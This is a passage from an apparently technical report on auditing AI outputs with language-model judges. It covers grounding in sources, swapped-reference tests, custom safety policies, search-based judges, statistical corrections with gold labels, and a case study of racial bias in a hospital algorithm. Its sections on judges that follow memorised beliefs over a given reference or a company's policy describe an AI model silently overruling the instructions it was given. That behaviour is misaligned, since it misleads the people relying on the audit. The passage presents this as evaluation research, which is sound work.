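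Three models then checked 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims passed. A model that flags at random scores 0.5. The three models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, but the choice of model changed the score by only about 0.02. A team on a budget would improve accuracy far more by giving a cheap model the source than by paying for a better model. A future model might remember more public facts, but it would still need to read a private file to check claims about it.

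The auditing model needs the correct source. Giving it the source for a different question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer, compared with 7.5 for the correct source. The model doesn't need the whole source, though. When shown only the sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, a model found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full text. The source helped little with long documents. On one set of long summaries, adding it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

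### When a reference answer gets in the way

Many test sets come with a model answer, and it is tempting to give this to the auditing model too. Kumar and colleagues tried it on news summaries, using a summary that a person had written as the reference:

| What the auditing model saw | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary under review | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
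| The summary and the article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The summary, the article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Adding the reference summary undid most of the benefit of the article, even though nothing was wrong with the summary. The likely reason is that two good summaries of one article select different facts, so a true sentence looks unsupported if the reference summary omits it. The auditing model seems to have compared the two summaries instead of searching the article. These figures depend partly on a small language model that matched complaints to sentences, but the experimental conditions ranked in the same order under a stricter matching method.

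On questions with a single correct answer, the result was the opposite. The reference answer alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 for the source material alone. An auditor can therefore use a reference answer when it covers every acceptable answer, but the source material is safer for open-ended work.

### Acting on an uninformed verdict

Some systems automatically revise their work in response to an auditing model's complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The responses initially met 84% of the requirements. After one round of revision based on complaints from a model that had not seen the instructions, they met 70%. They met 87% when the system was told to revise without being given any complaints, and 88% when the complaints came from a model that had seen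 the instructions.

The uninformed model's complaints led the system to fix 90 requirements and break 331 that it had already met. In a smaller test, the auditing model saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as can happen when a company keeps its rules in a separate system prompt. Revision still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. On a set of factual questions, the uninformed model's complaints lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, but telling the system to revise without any complaints lowered it by 3.0. The evidence that uninformed complaints are worse than none therefore comes mainly from the instruction-following test.

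Kumar and colleagues all work at a company, Hosho, and stored their predictions in a private repository that outsiders can't check. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the standard they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions they had drawn from a theory of control systems failed. These failures do little to weaken the evidence for the gap between informed and uninformed models, because the gap held up across several datasets and much of the evidence for it comes from labels that other researchers had published.

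### Swapping the reference

Once the auditing model can see the reference, a tester can change the reference to check whether the model follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) did this with thirteen models and four sets of questions.

They began with a question and its reference answer, for example that Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is Shere Khan. They replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type, in this case Bing Russell, an actor. A language model then wrote one sentence giving the original answer and another giving the swapped one. This produced four pairings, and the auditing model had to mark each answer against the reference it was given:

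| Reference | Answer under review | Verdict that follows the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

The first two pairings give the model's accuracy with the original reference, and the last two give its accuracy with the swapped one. The accuracy gap is the difference between these two accuracies. A model that only compares the answer with the reference would have a gap of zero.

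On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, a gap of 48.7 points. GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. The swapped pairings show that models with poor scores failed in different ways:

| Model | Accepted answers that matched the swapped reference | Rejected the original answers | Accuracy with swapped references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 23.1% | 35.1% |
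| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 24.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o failed mostly by rejecting answers that agreed with the reference. In an audit, this would raise false alarms, which someone might investigate. The two Qwen models accepted about three quarters of the answers that contradicted the reference but matched common knowledge. This is worse for an audit because it reintroduces false agreement. If the audited system repeats a popular misconception, a model like these will usually accept it even when given a record that contradicts it.

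The models could compare an answer with a swapped reference. Where a model's own answer to a question differed from the original reference, Lee and colleagues used the model's answer as the swapped reference, and the accuracy gap almost disappeared. The gap was largest for facts that never change and for swaps that introduced famous people, and smaller for facts that change quickly. Models therefore seem least likely to follow a reference on subjects they have learned the most about, where a misconception from the shared corpus is also likely to be firmly established.

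A model is arguably right to reject the claim that Bing Russell is Mowgli's enemy, but a real record that contradicts common belief is usually less absurd. Lee and colleagues also tested plausible wrong answers. GPT-4o did better on these, with 77.1% accuracy on the science questions, and GPT-5 reached 98.1%.

GPT-5's results suggest that newer models may have largely overcome this problem for short factual answers. But Lee and colleagues tested no model more recent than GPT-5, and its remaining errors were mostly the dangerous kind, in which it passed an answer that contradicted the reference. When the references were randomly swapped, it passed 8.2% of the original answers. Some of that is ordinary error, since it also passed about 5% of mismatched answers when given the original reference.

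Changing the prompt helped less than changing the model. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its gap on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step widened the gap to 66.2 points, because it recalled the usual answer while reasoning and then favored that answer over the reference.

### When the reference is a written policy

Sometimes the reference is a set of rules about what an AI system may do. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would apply safety policies that differed from the usual one. One policy allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content. Another banned even neutral information on sensitive subjects.

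On a set of prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed about 5% on average. The models were also just as accurate under the standard policy when the researchers left it out of the prompt, so a test with only that policy would not have shown whether the models were using it.

The researchers then removed the words "safe" and "unsafe" and asked the models to sort the same prompts into classes 1 and 2, with the same definitions. This more than doubled the share of required changes that the models made. The models could evidently apply the rules, but the word "unsafe" brought in a definition from their training. Neutral labels are an easy way to improve any audit against a company's own policy, although the models still did not fully comply.

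Alloula and colleagues also gave the models short explanations of unfamiliar words and events in the prompts. The models changed their verdicts more often when the words in a prompt were rare in a large collection of web text, which fits the results of the swapped-reference test. Models that adapted more readily to a new policy were not consistently more or less accurate, so an auditor who picks the most accurate model on a standard test may choose one that ignores the policy.

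### Who should write the reference answer

If nobody has a reference answer, a team can ask the auditing model to write one before it grades. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, compared this with reference answers that people had written or corrected. They collected 1,200 answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and had three analysts label each one. The auditing models then had to pick the correct answer from pairs containing one right and one wrong answer. These are GPT-4o's kappas with the human labels:

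| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer itself | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| An answer a person wrote | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Writing its own reference helped GPT-4o on the questions it could already answer. On the others, it graded against an incorrect reference. The drop from 0.28 to 0.14 is within the margin of error, but the rise to 0.80 is not. Averaging over all the questions would hide most of this problem, because GPT-4o could answer most of them.

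The human references have an advantage in this comparison because the analysts saw them while labelling the answers, just as the German physicians saw the flashcards. The comparison is still useful because the questions had definite answers and at least two checks had confirmed each new finance reference.

A model may be able to write the reference, as long as a person verifies it. When Krumdick and colleagues used only GPT-4o answers that people had judged correct, the auditing models' average kappa was 0.61, not significantly different from the 0.69 they reached with human references on the same questions. Unverified references are risky. The researchers checked 40 GPT-4-written references in MT-Bench, a widely used test, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of an ordinary triangle as zero.

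Making a model follow whatever reference it is given can also do harm when the reference is wrong. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the references, kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference. In a few cases, a model identified the reference as wrong and graded the answer correctly. An auditor would want to keep that ability, but can't let the model silently overrule the reference. A sensible compromise is to have the model report separately whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference seems wrong. The first output decides the verdict, and a person looks into the second.

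### Web search as the source

An auditing model with no record to consult can search the web. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested a system that searches when it is unsure. In one example, Qwen3-8B answered that Steve Carell voiced a surfer in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Qwen3-14B, the auditing model, approved this answer and called it "a well-documented fact". After a search, it found that the actor was Johnny Depp and changed its verdict.

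Search results could greatly improve a model's judgments. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to one set of questions without searching, its judgments were right 44% of the time, worse than a coin toss. With search results, they were right 88% of the time.

The system first judges an answer from stored knowledge and computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". If the score is below a first threshold, it accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches and judges again. If the new score is above a second threshold, it abstains and leaves the answer for a person to judge.

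To set the thresholds, Badshah and colleagues tried every pair of thresholds on sets of about 1,000 questions with known answers. For each pair, they counted how many verdicts the system would accept and how many of those would be wrong. Suppose the system accepts 500 verdicts with one pair, and 80 are wrong. The observed error rate is 16%, but the true rate could be higher, so they calculate an upper limit with 95% confidence, which here is about 19%. If the user wants at most 20% of accepted verdicts to be wrong, this pair qualifies. With 95 errors, the upper limit would be about 22%, and the pair would not qualify. The system uses the qualifying pair that accepts the most verdicts.

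The mathematical guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Searching through many pairs makes it more likely that the chosen pair did well by chance. A stricter version corrects for the search but accepts far fewer verdicts. At a 20% error limit, the share accepted fell from 74% to 30% on one set of questions and from 82% to 5% on another. The uncorrected version still stayed within its error limits on the held-out questions.

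The guarantee limits the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, but it does not distinguish missed faults from false alarms, which matters more for an audit. If 10% of the answers are faulty, a system that passes every answer without checking any still satisfies a 15% limit.

The system also skips the search when it is confident. On one set of trivia questions with a 20% limit, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of the answers from stored knowledge. The auditing model is likely to be confident about a misconception that both models learned from the shared corpus, so it may never look it up. Searching every time would take more computing but would better suit an audit for shared errors.

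The guarantee also depends on the labels. Badshah and colleagues had a small language model decide whether each answer matched the answer key, so any mistakes it made were treated as correct labels. The guarantee no longer holds if the user changes the task, the audited system or the auditing model, or if the quality of the search results changes. When the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, many of the results were different pages, but error rates stayed within the limits. Three months is a short test, given how quickly the share of machine-written pages is growing.

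### Remedies and their limits

The surest way to stop a model from overriding a reference is to have ordinary code make the comparison. If a medical guideline gives a dose of 20 mg, the auditing model can read the audited system's answer, without seeing the guideline, and return only the recommended dose. A program then compares that dose with the guideline's. The model might still misread the answer, but it never has to choose between the guideline and what it learned in training.

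Code is much worse at comparing free text. Krumdick and colleagues tried programs that picked whichever of two answers was more similar to the human-written reference. The best program had a kappa of 0.38, while the language models ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. Kumar and colleagues had more success with a small model trained only to decide whether one statement follows from another. On answers based on retrieved passages, it found about as many errors as a language model, with a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries, which paraphrase their sources more freely, it wrongly flagged 92% of the correct ones.

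A second remedy is to make the auditing model cite its evidence. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences in the source and required a citation for every complaint. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer, while the share of errors the model found fell by only half a percentage point. A program can confirm that a cited sentence exists, but deciding whether it supports the complaint takes another judgement. The rule also didn't require citations for claims the model passed. An auditor worried about shared misconceptions should require those too, and treat a claim with no supporting sentence as unverified, much as VeriFact did with its "Not Addressed" verdict.

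Abstention helps only if the auditing model is uncertain where it is wrong, and it can leave most answers without a verdict. When Badshah and colleagues allowed 5% of accepted verdicts to be wrong, their main system accepted verdicts on at most 21% of the answers in any test. They used small auditing models, so a system with stronger ones would probably accept more.

Someone should then review the rest without seeing the model's provisional verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024), in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. If reviewers did the same, using their decisions to correct the auditing model would reinforce its mistakes.

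None of these remedies shows in advance whether a particular model will follow a particular reference, but a team can run its own swapped-reference test before relying on one. The team would take a sample of real records, change the relevant fact in each, and write one answer that matches the original and one that matches the altered version. It should report results for the four pairings of record and answer separately, because the average doesn't distinguish a model that rejects correct answers from one that passes misconceptions. Records that already contradict common belief, such as a recently revised dose, are the most informative because the team can use them without inventing anything. The team should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt, because both greatly affected Lee and colleagues' results.

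## How many independent labels an audit needs

Even an auditing model that follows its reference makes mistakes, so its acceptance rate is not the audited system's true score. A tester can correct the rate with gold labels on a small random sample. This sample usually has to be more than half the size needed without an auditing model.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

Suppose an auditing model judges 10,000 of a system's answers and accepts 90% of them. Experts then label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and the auditing model judges those too:

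| | Experts say correct | Experts say wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Model rejects | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The model wrongly accepted 10% of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 2%, so its acceptance rate was eight points too high. Subtracting eight points from 90% gives 82%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. If "correct" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0, then

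estimate = average verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (label − verdict) on the labelled answers

which is 0.90 + (4 − 20)/200 = 0.82.

The labels alone also give 164/200, or 82%. What the 10,000 verdicts add is precision, which the standard error measures. This is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the truth because of chance in the sampling. For the labels alone it is √(0.82 × 0.18/200), or 2.7 points. For the corrected estimate it is

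√(0.90 × 0.10/10,000 + (0.12 − 0.08²)/200) = 2.4 points

The first term comes from the 10,000 verdicts and is tiny. Nearly all the error comes from the second term, the uncertainty in the correction, because labels and verdicts differ on 12% of answers.

A weighted version does slightly better:

estimate = average label + w × (average verdict on the 10,000 − average verdict on the 200)

A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, and a weight of 0 leaves the auditing model out. The best weight is the covariance between labels and verdicts, divided by the variance of the verdicts and by 1 + 200/10,000. Here it is 0.062/(0.09 × 1.02), or 0.68. If the model had accepted 92% of the labelled answers but 90% of the rest, the labelled answers would probably have been a bit easier than the rest, and this weight would lower the estimate by 0.68 × 2, or about 1.4 points. In the table the two rates are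 equal, so the estimate stays at 82%, but the standard error falls to 2.3 points. Experts working without the auditing model would need about 280 labels to match that.

The auditing model's 10,000 verdicts are worth about 80 labels, and adding more verdicts hardly helps. To estimate the score to within three points at 95% confidence, a tester would need 630 labels with no auditing model, about 455 with 10,000 verdicts, and about 448 with a million.

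### Correcting by error rates

A tester can also use the formula for estimating how common faults are from planted ones. The model rejected 16 of the 36 wrong answers, a true positive rate of 44.4%, and 4 of the 164 correct ones, a false positive rate of 2.4%. It rejected 10% of the 10,000, so the share of wrong answers is

(0.10 − 0.024) / (0.444 − 0.024) = 0.18

and the system's score is again 82%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and was designed for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

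This correction gives the same estimate but is much less precise. Its standard error is 4.3 points, by a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), so the tester would have done better to ignore the auditing model and use the 200 labels alone. The error is large because the true positive rate is estimated from only 36 answers, and dividing by 0.42 more than doubles any error in the numerator. If the tester knew both rates exactly, the standard error would be 0.7 points. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than this correction in large samples.

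A tester can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them to correct its verdicts on other audited systems without collecting new labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the verdicts uncorrected. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind (95% confidence interval: 19 to 49).

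The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The difference between its true and false positive rates was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies errors about elevenfold. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too high.

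A tester can check whether the rates differ before sharing them, but that takes labels for every model, which uses up much of the saving. The shared correction can also be wrong even when the check passes. On maths questions, the rates didn't differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically tied.

### Why the value of the labels can at most double

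A cleverer formula would not get much more out of the verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen items, no unbiased method (one that is right on average) beats the weighted estimate above. Even with unlimited verdicts, it multiplies the value of the labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and gold labels. In the example ρ is 0.54, which gives 1.41.

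Their main theorem covers auditing models that agree with the gold labels no more often than the audited system is right. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so using the auditing model can at most halve the number of gold labels an audit needs.

Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 answers and the auditing model is no more accurate, so it makes at least 10 mistakes. The most useful way to make only 10 is to reject all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones. Every acceptance is then reliable, but half the rejections are wrong. Without the model's verdicts, the variance of a label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With them, only the 20% of answers that the model rejected are uncertain, so the variance falls to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Each label is therefore as informative as 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels without the verdicts. If the system and the auditing model were both right 99% of the time, the same calculation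 would give 1.98.

The proof shows that no other pattern of mistakes gives a higher ρ². Dorner and colleagues hold the two accuracies fixed, vary the share of wrong answers that the auditing model catches, and use calculus to show that ρ² is highest when it catches either none or all of them. If it catches none, ρ² is at most 1/9. If it catches all of them and both accuracies equal a high value a, ρ² is 1 − 1/(2a), which approaches one half as a approaches 100% but never reaches it.

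In the 200-answer example, the auditing model agrees with the experts 88% of the time, and the system it judges is right 82% of the time. Because the model is better than the system, a more general version of the theorem applies. The model makes 12 mistakes for every 18 the system makes, so the limit on the gain is 2 × 18/12, or 3. The actual gain of 1.4 is well below that limit.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible gain from real results. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they graded one model's answers using another's as the key. The gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 in place of the expert judges, the gain sometimes approached two but never exceeded it. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model they tried judged the weakest. Letting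 the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped, but it raised only one more case above two, and only slightly.

The experiments date from 2024, but the theorem also applies to newer models. To get around the theorem, an audit needs a task where checking is much easier than answering. Comparing a claim with a nurse's note may well be such a task, but grading exam answers from memory is not.

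The limit is tightest for systems that are nearly always right. The auditing model in the earlier example catches 80% of faults and flags 5% of sound items. If 10% of items are faulty, it makes randomly chosen labels worth up to 1.86 times as much. If 1% are faulty, it makes them worth at most 1.11 times as much, because most of its flags are false alarms.

### How an accurate judge can reverse a ranking

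A tester who only wants to know which of two systems is better still needs independent labels, because a judge with no answer key can rank the worse system higher. Suppose the judge is right on 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions, system A is right on the same 84 and 4 more, and system B is right on the same 84 and 10 more. The judge agrees with A on 96 questions and with B on 90, so it scores A higher even though B is more accurate.

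The judge marks an answer correct if it matches its own. A matches the judge on the 84 questions both got right and the 12 both got wrong, so it scores 96. B matches the judge on the same 84 and on 6 that both got wrong, so it scores 90. The judge marks each of B's extra correct answers as a mistake, so B ranks below A even though it is more accurate. This happens whenever the systems are right on every question the judge gets right, because each system's score then equals the judge's accuracy plus the system's own error rate.

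To illustrate the full reversal, Dorner and colleagues made fictitious better models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to MMLU, then had GPT-4 grade them. But when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, graded ten leading real models, it scrambled their order badly but did not reverse it.

High agreement with experts does little to prevent this. If a judge agrees with the gold labels on a share r of items, its scores can still be too high or too low by up to 1 − r. The ranking of two systems is therefore safe only if they differ by more than 2(1 − r), or 24 points at 88% agreement. To separate systems two points apart, the judge would need over 99% agreement on both.

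On the other hand, a judge can be wrong very often and still rank systems well. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the right answer to only 60% of the MMLU questions and a random wrong answer to the rest, and it ranked the models almost perfectly. Its mistakes were independent of the models' mistakes, so it lowered every model's score in much the same way.

### Passing or failing a system

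Sometimes a regulator only needs to know whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a test for this that allows for an imperfect judge. Say the limit is 25% wrong answers. A system exactly at the limit would lead the auditing model in the example to reject

0.25 × 44.4% + 0.75 × 2.4% = 12.9%

of its answers. The model rejected only 10%, which looks like a pass. But both error rates are estimates from 200 labels, so the test lowers the cutoff to keep the risk of passing a bad system at about 5%. The new cutoff is 9.2%, and the system doesn't pass.

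An ordinary test on the 200 labels alone would have passed the system, since 18% of those answers were wrong and the cutoff would have been 20%. Feng and colleagues give a condition for when an auditing model helps, and this model doesn't meet it. A model that caught 90% of wrong answers and rejected 2% of correct ones would meet it easily. In their experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference were usually better than their own test at passing systems that deserved to pass, but their test shows the tester the auditing model's error rates. The 5% guarantee relies on approximations that can fail when very few labelled items are faulty, which is common in safety audits.

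In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) assume only that each error rate lies within a range. They calculate the ranges from the labels, so that each has a 75% chance of containing the true rate. For the true positive rate in the example, the range would be roughly 36% to 54%. They then look for the failure rate that best fits the labels and the verdicts together, while keeping both error rates within their ranges.

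Confining the rates in this way reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and giving each group its own ranges reduced it by up to about 30%. Confining the rates also introduces some bias. If a tester sets a range that doesn't contain the true rate, collecting more data won't remove the resulting error.

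### A bias that more comparisons can't reveal

In many tests, the auditing model judges which of two answers is better. These models often prefer longer answers, and developers try to estimate that preference from the comparisons and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the comparisons don't contain the information needed to do this.

Suppose a judge's choices fit a score of 3 for every long answer and 1 for every short one. The long answers could be better by two points, or all the answers could be equally good and the judge could be adding two points for length. Both explanations predict the same verdict on every pair. In 48 sets of real comparisons, every size of length bonus fitted the data equally well, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons.

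A statistical correction therefore has to assume that longer answers aren't really better. Xu and colleagues built a test where this was true, and correcting five cheap, biased judges raised the share of the best answers they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. On a set of news summaries, where people did rate longer ones higher, the same correction lowered that share from 52% to 43%.

A tester can use a few trusted labels to tell which situation they are in. Xu and colleagues applied the correction only if the corrected verdicts agreed with the trusted labels at least as well as the raw verdicts did. With ten or more trusted labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. The rule applied a helpful correction only 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% with forty.

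The other remedy needs no labels. The tester writes a short and a long version of each answer with the same content, so any preference the judge shows between them must come from the length. This works because a tester can change an answer's length without changing whether it is right. Finding a misconception that the judge shares with the audited system still takes outside labels, because there is no equivalent test for it.

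### Choosing which items to label

The calculations so far assume that experts label a random sample. Choosing the sample more carefully can save some of their time.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how closely a judge's scores track human ones. The researchers drew 20 random subsets of the items and measured how well the judge agreed with several other models on each. People then labeled only the subset where this agreement was closest to its already known value for the full set. Over 15 datasets, the estimates had 18.7% less error than estimates from a random subset, and reaching a given accuracy took 32.5% fewer labels. However, the estimates are not guaranteed to be right on average. The method also can't make the subset more representative of mistakes that all the models share, because the models agree on those items.

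*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these corrections, lists several methods that concentrate labels on items where the auditing model is unsure. This is efficient but can miss shared misconceptions, so every item needs some chance of selection. If experts label one in ten uncertain items and one in a hundred confident ones, each labeled confident item has to count ten times as much in the estimate as each labeled uncertain one.

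Targeting helps most when faults are rare. If 1% of items are faulty, and the auditing model catches 80% of faults and flags 5% of sound items, it flags about 6% of all items. The most efficient split of 200 labels puts about 63 on flagged items and the other 137 on passed items. In theory, this makes the 200 labels as useful as almost 500 random ones. The gain can exceed the factor-of-two limit because that limit applies only to random samples.

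In practice the gain is less certain. Only about one passed item in 470 is faulty, so three times out of four the experts will find no faults among the 137. They then can't rule out a fault rate of 2% among passed items, which would triple the estimated number of faults. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, they would need to label about 600 passed items and find no faults.

### When the labels repeat the auditing model's mistakes

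All of these methods treat the gold labels as correct, but labellers may share the auditing model's mistakes, for instance because they consulted a similar model. Suppose the experts in the 200-answer example mark 10 of the 20 answers the model wrongly accepted as correct. The model then appears to wrongly accept 5% of answers instead of 10%, and the estimate becomes 90 − 5 + 2 = 87%.

The effect is very different if the experts mislabel the same number of answers at random:

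| | Correct labels | 10 random errors | 10 errors shared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated score | 82% | 79% | 87% |
| Standard error | 2.4 points | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Agreement between labels and model | 88% | 84% | 93% |

Random errors also bias the estimate, but they make the auditing model look worse and the result less certain, which might lead someone to investigate, whereas shared errors have the opposite effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 91%, which excludes the true score, and more labels from the same experts would only narrow it around 87%. Dropping the auditing model wouldn't help, because the labels alone also give 87%. The problem can't be detected from the data, because a system that was right 87% of the time could produce the same labels and verdicts.

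*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) provides some direct evidence that this happens. Annotators sorted quotes into categories, some after seeing a language model's suggestions. The models scored significantly higher against labels from annotators who had reviewed suggestions than against labels from those who had seen none. The task was subjective, so neither set of labels was definitively correct, but only the labels made without suggestions were independent of the models.

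Feng and colleagues warn that any bias in the human labels carries over into their pass-or-fail test, and the same is true of every correction described here. The remedy is to use a better source, such as a verified record or a later outcome, to recheck some of the answers that both the experts and the auditing model accepted. In the example, both accepted 170 answers, 10 of which were wrong. Rechecking a random 50 of these would find about three errors on average, and at least one 97% of the time. If the tester found three, they could subtract 3/50 of the 85% that both accepted, or about five percentage points, which would bring the estimate back to 82%. A correction based on three errors is rough, but without the recheck the tester would have no sign that the estimate needed correcting.

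## How the choice of reference changes the verdict

A reference is valid to the extent that it measures what the audit is meant to find out. An auditor can collect plenty of labels from an independent source and still reach the wrong verdict if those labels measure something else. For example, a dictionary is an independent and valid reference for the spelling in a medical chatbot's answers, but it can't show whether the advice is safe. A subtler mistake of this kind went unnoticed for years in software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

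### A health algorithm that looked fair by cost and biased by illness

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who needs one most. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues) examined one of the most widely used products. The software turned a patient's insurance claims from one year into a risk score for the next, without using race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

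Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They compared the scores with what happened afterwards, using two different references:

| Reference | Patients compared | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs the next year | Median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Medical costs the next year | Top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
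| Active chronic illnesses | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The software looked fair when judged by cost, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score, so the software was biased when judged by illness. At the same score, they also had worse blood pressure readings and worse results on blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

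The two references gave different results because the developer had trained the software to predict cost. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because Black patients faced barriers to getting care and doctors treated them differently. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have understated their needs.

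The bills were an independent record of spending, since they came from actual treatment and most of them didn't exist when the software produced its scores. But when the bills were used to measure illness, their errors were not independent of the software's, because both understated the needs of the same patients. Whether a reference's errors are independent depends on what the auditor uses it to measure. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. That evaluation was not a substantive audit for racial bias in who gets care, because the software could have predicted cost just as accurately however biased it was.

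Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. These are the results for the 3% of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest:

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
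| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three algorithms were reasonably good at finding both costly and sick patients, so a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first algorithm to the last. Doctors' judgement at the hospital did little to compensate for the original score. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

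The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients of its own. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the two teams changed the software's target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sells the software, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), UnitedHealth answered that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The answer was accurate, but the regulators had asked about patients' needs. UnitedHealth also said the product uses more than 600 clinical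 measures to identify gaps in care, which hospitals can address.

Illness is a better reference than cost for deciding who needs care, but a count of chronic illnesses includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed, so it may also understate the needs of people with poor access to care. The programmes are meant for the patients who would benefit most, and hospitals assume that these are the sickest. Measuring benefit directly would take an experiment that gave only some patients a place.

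### Radiology tools and labels that doctors doubted

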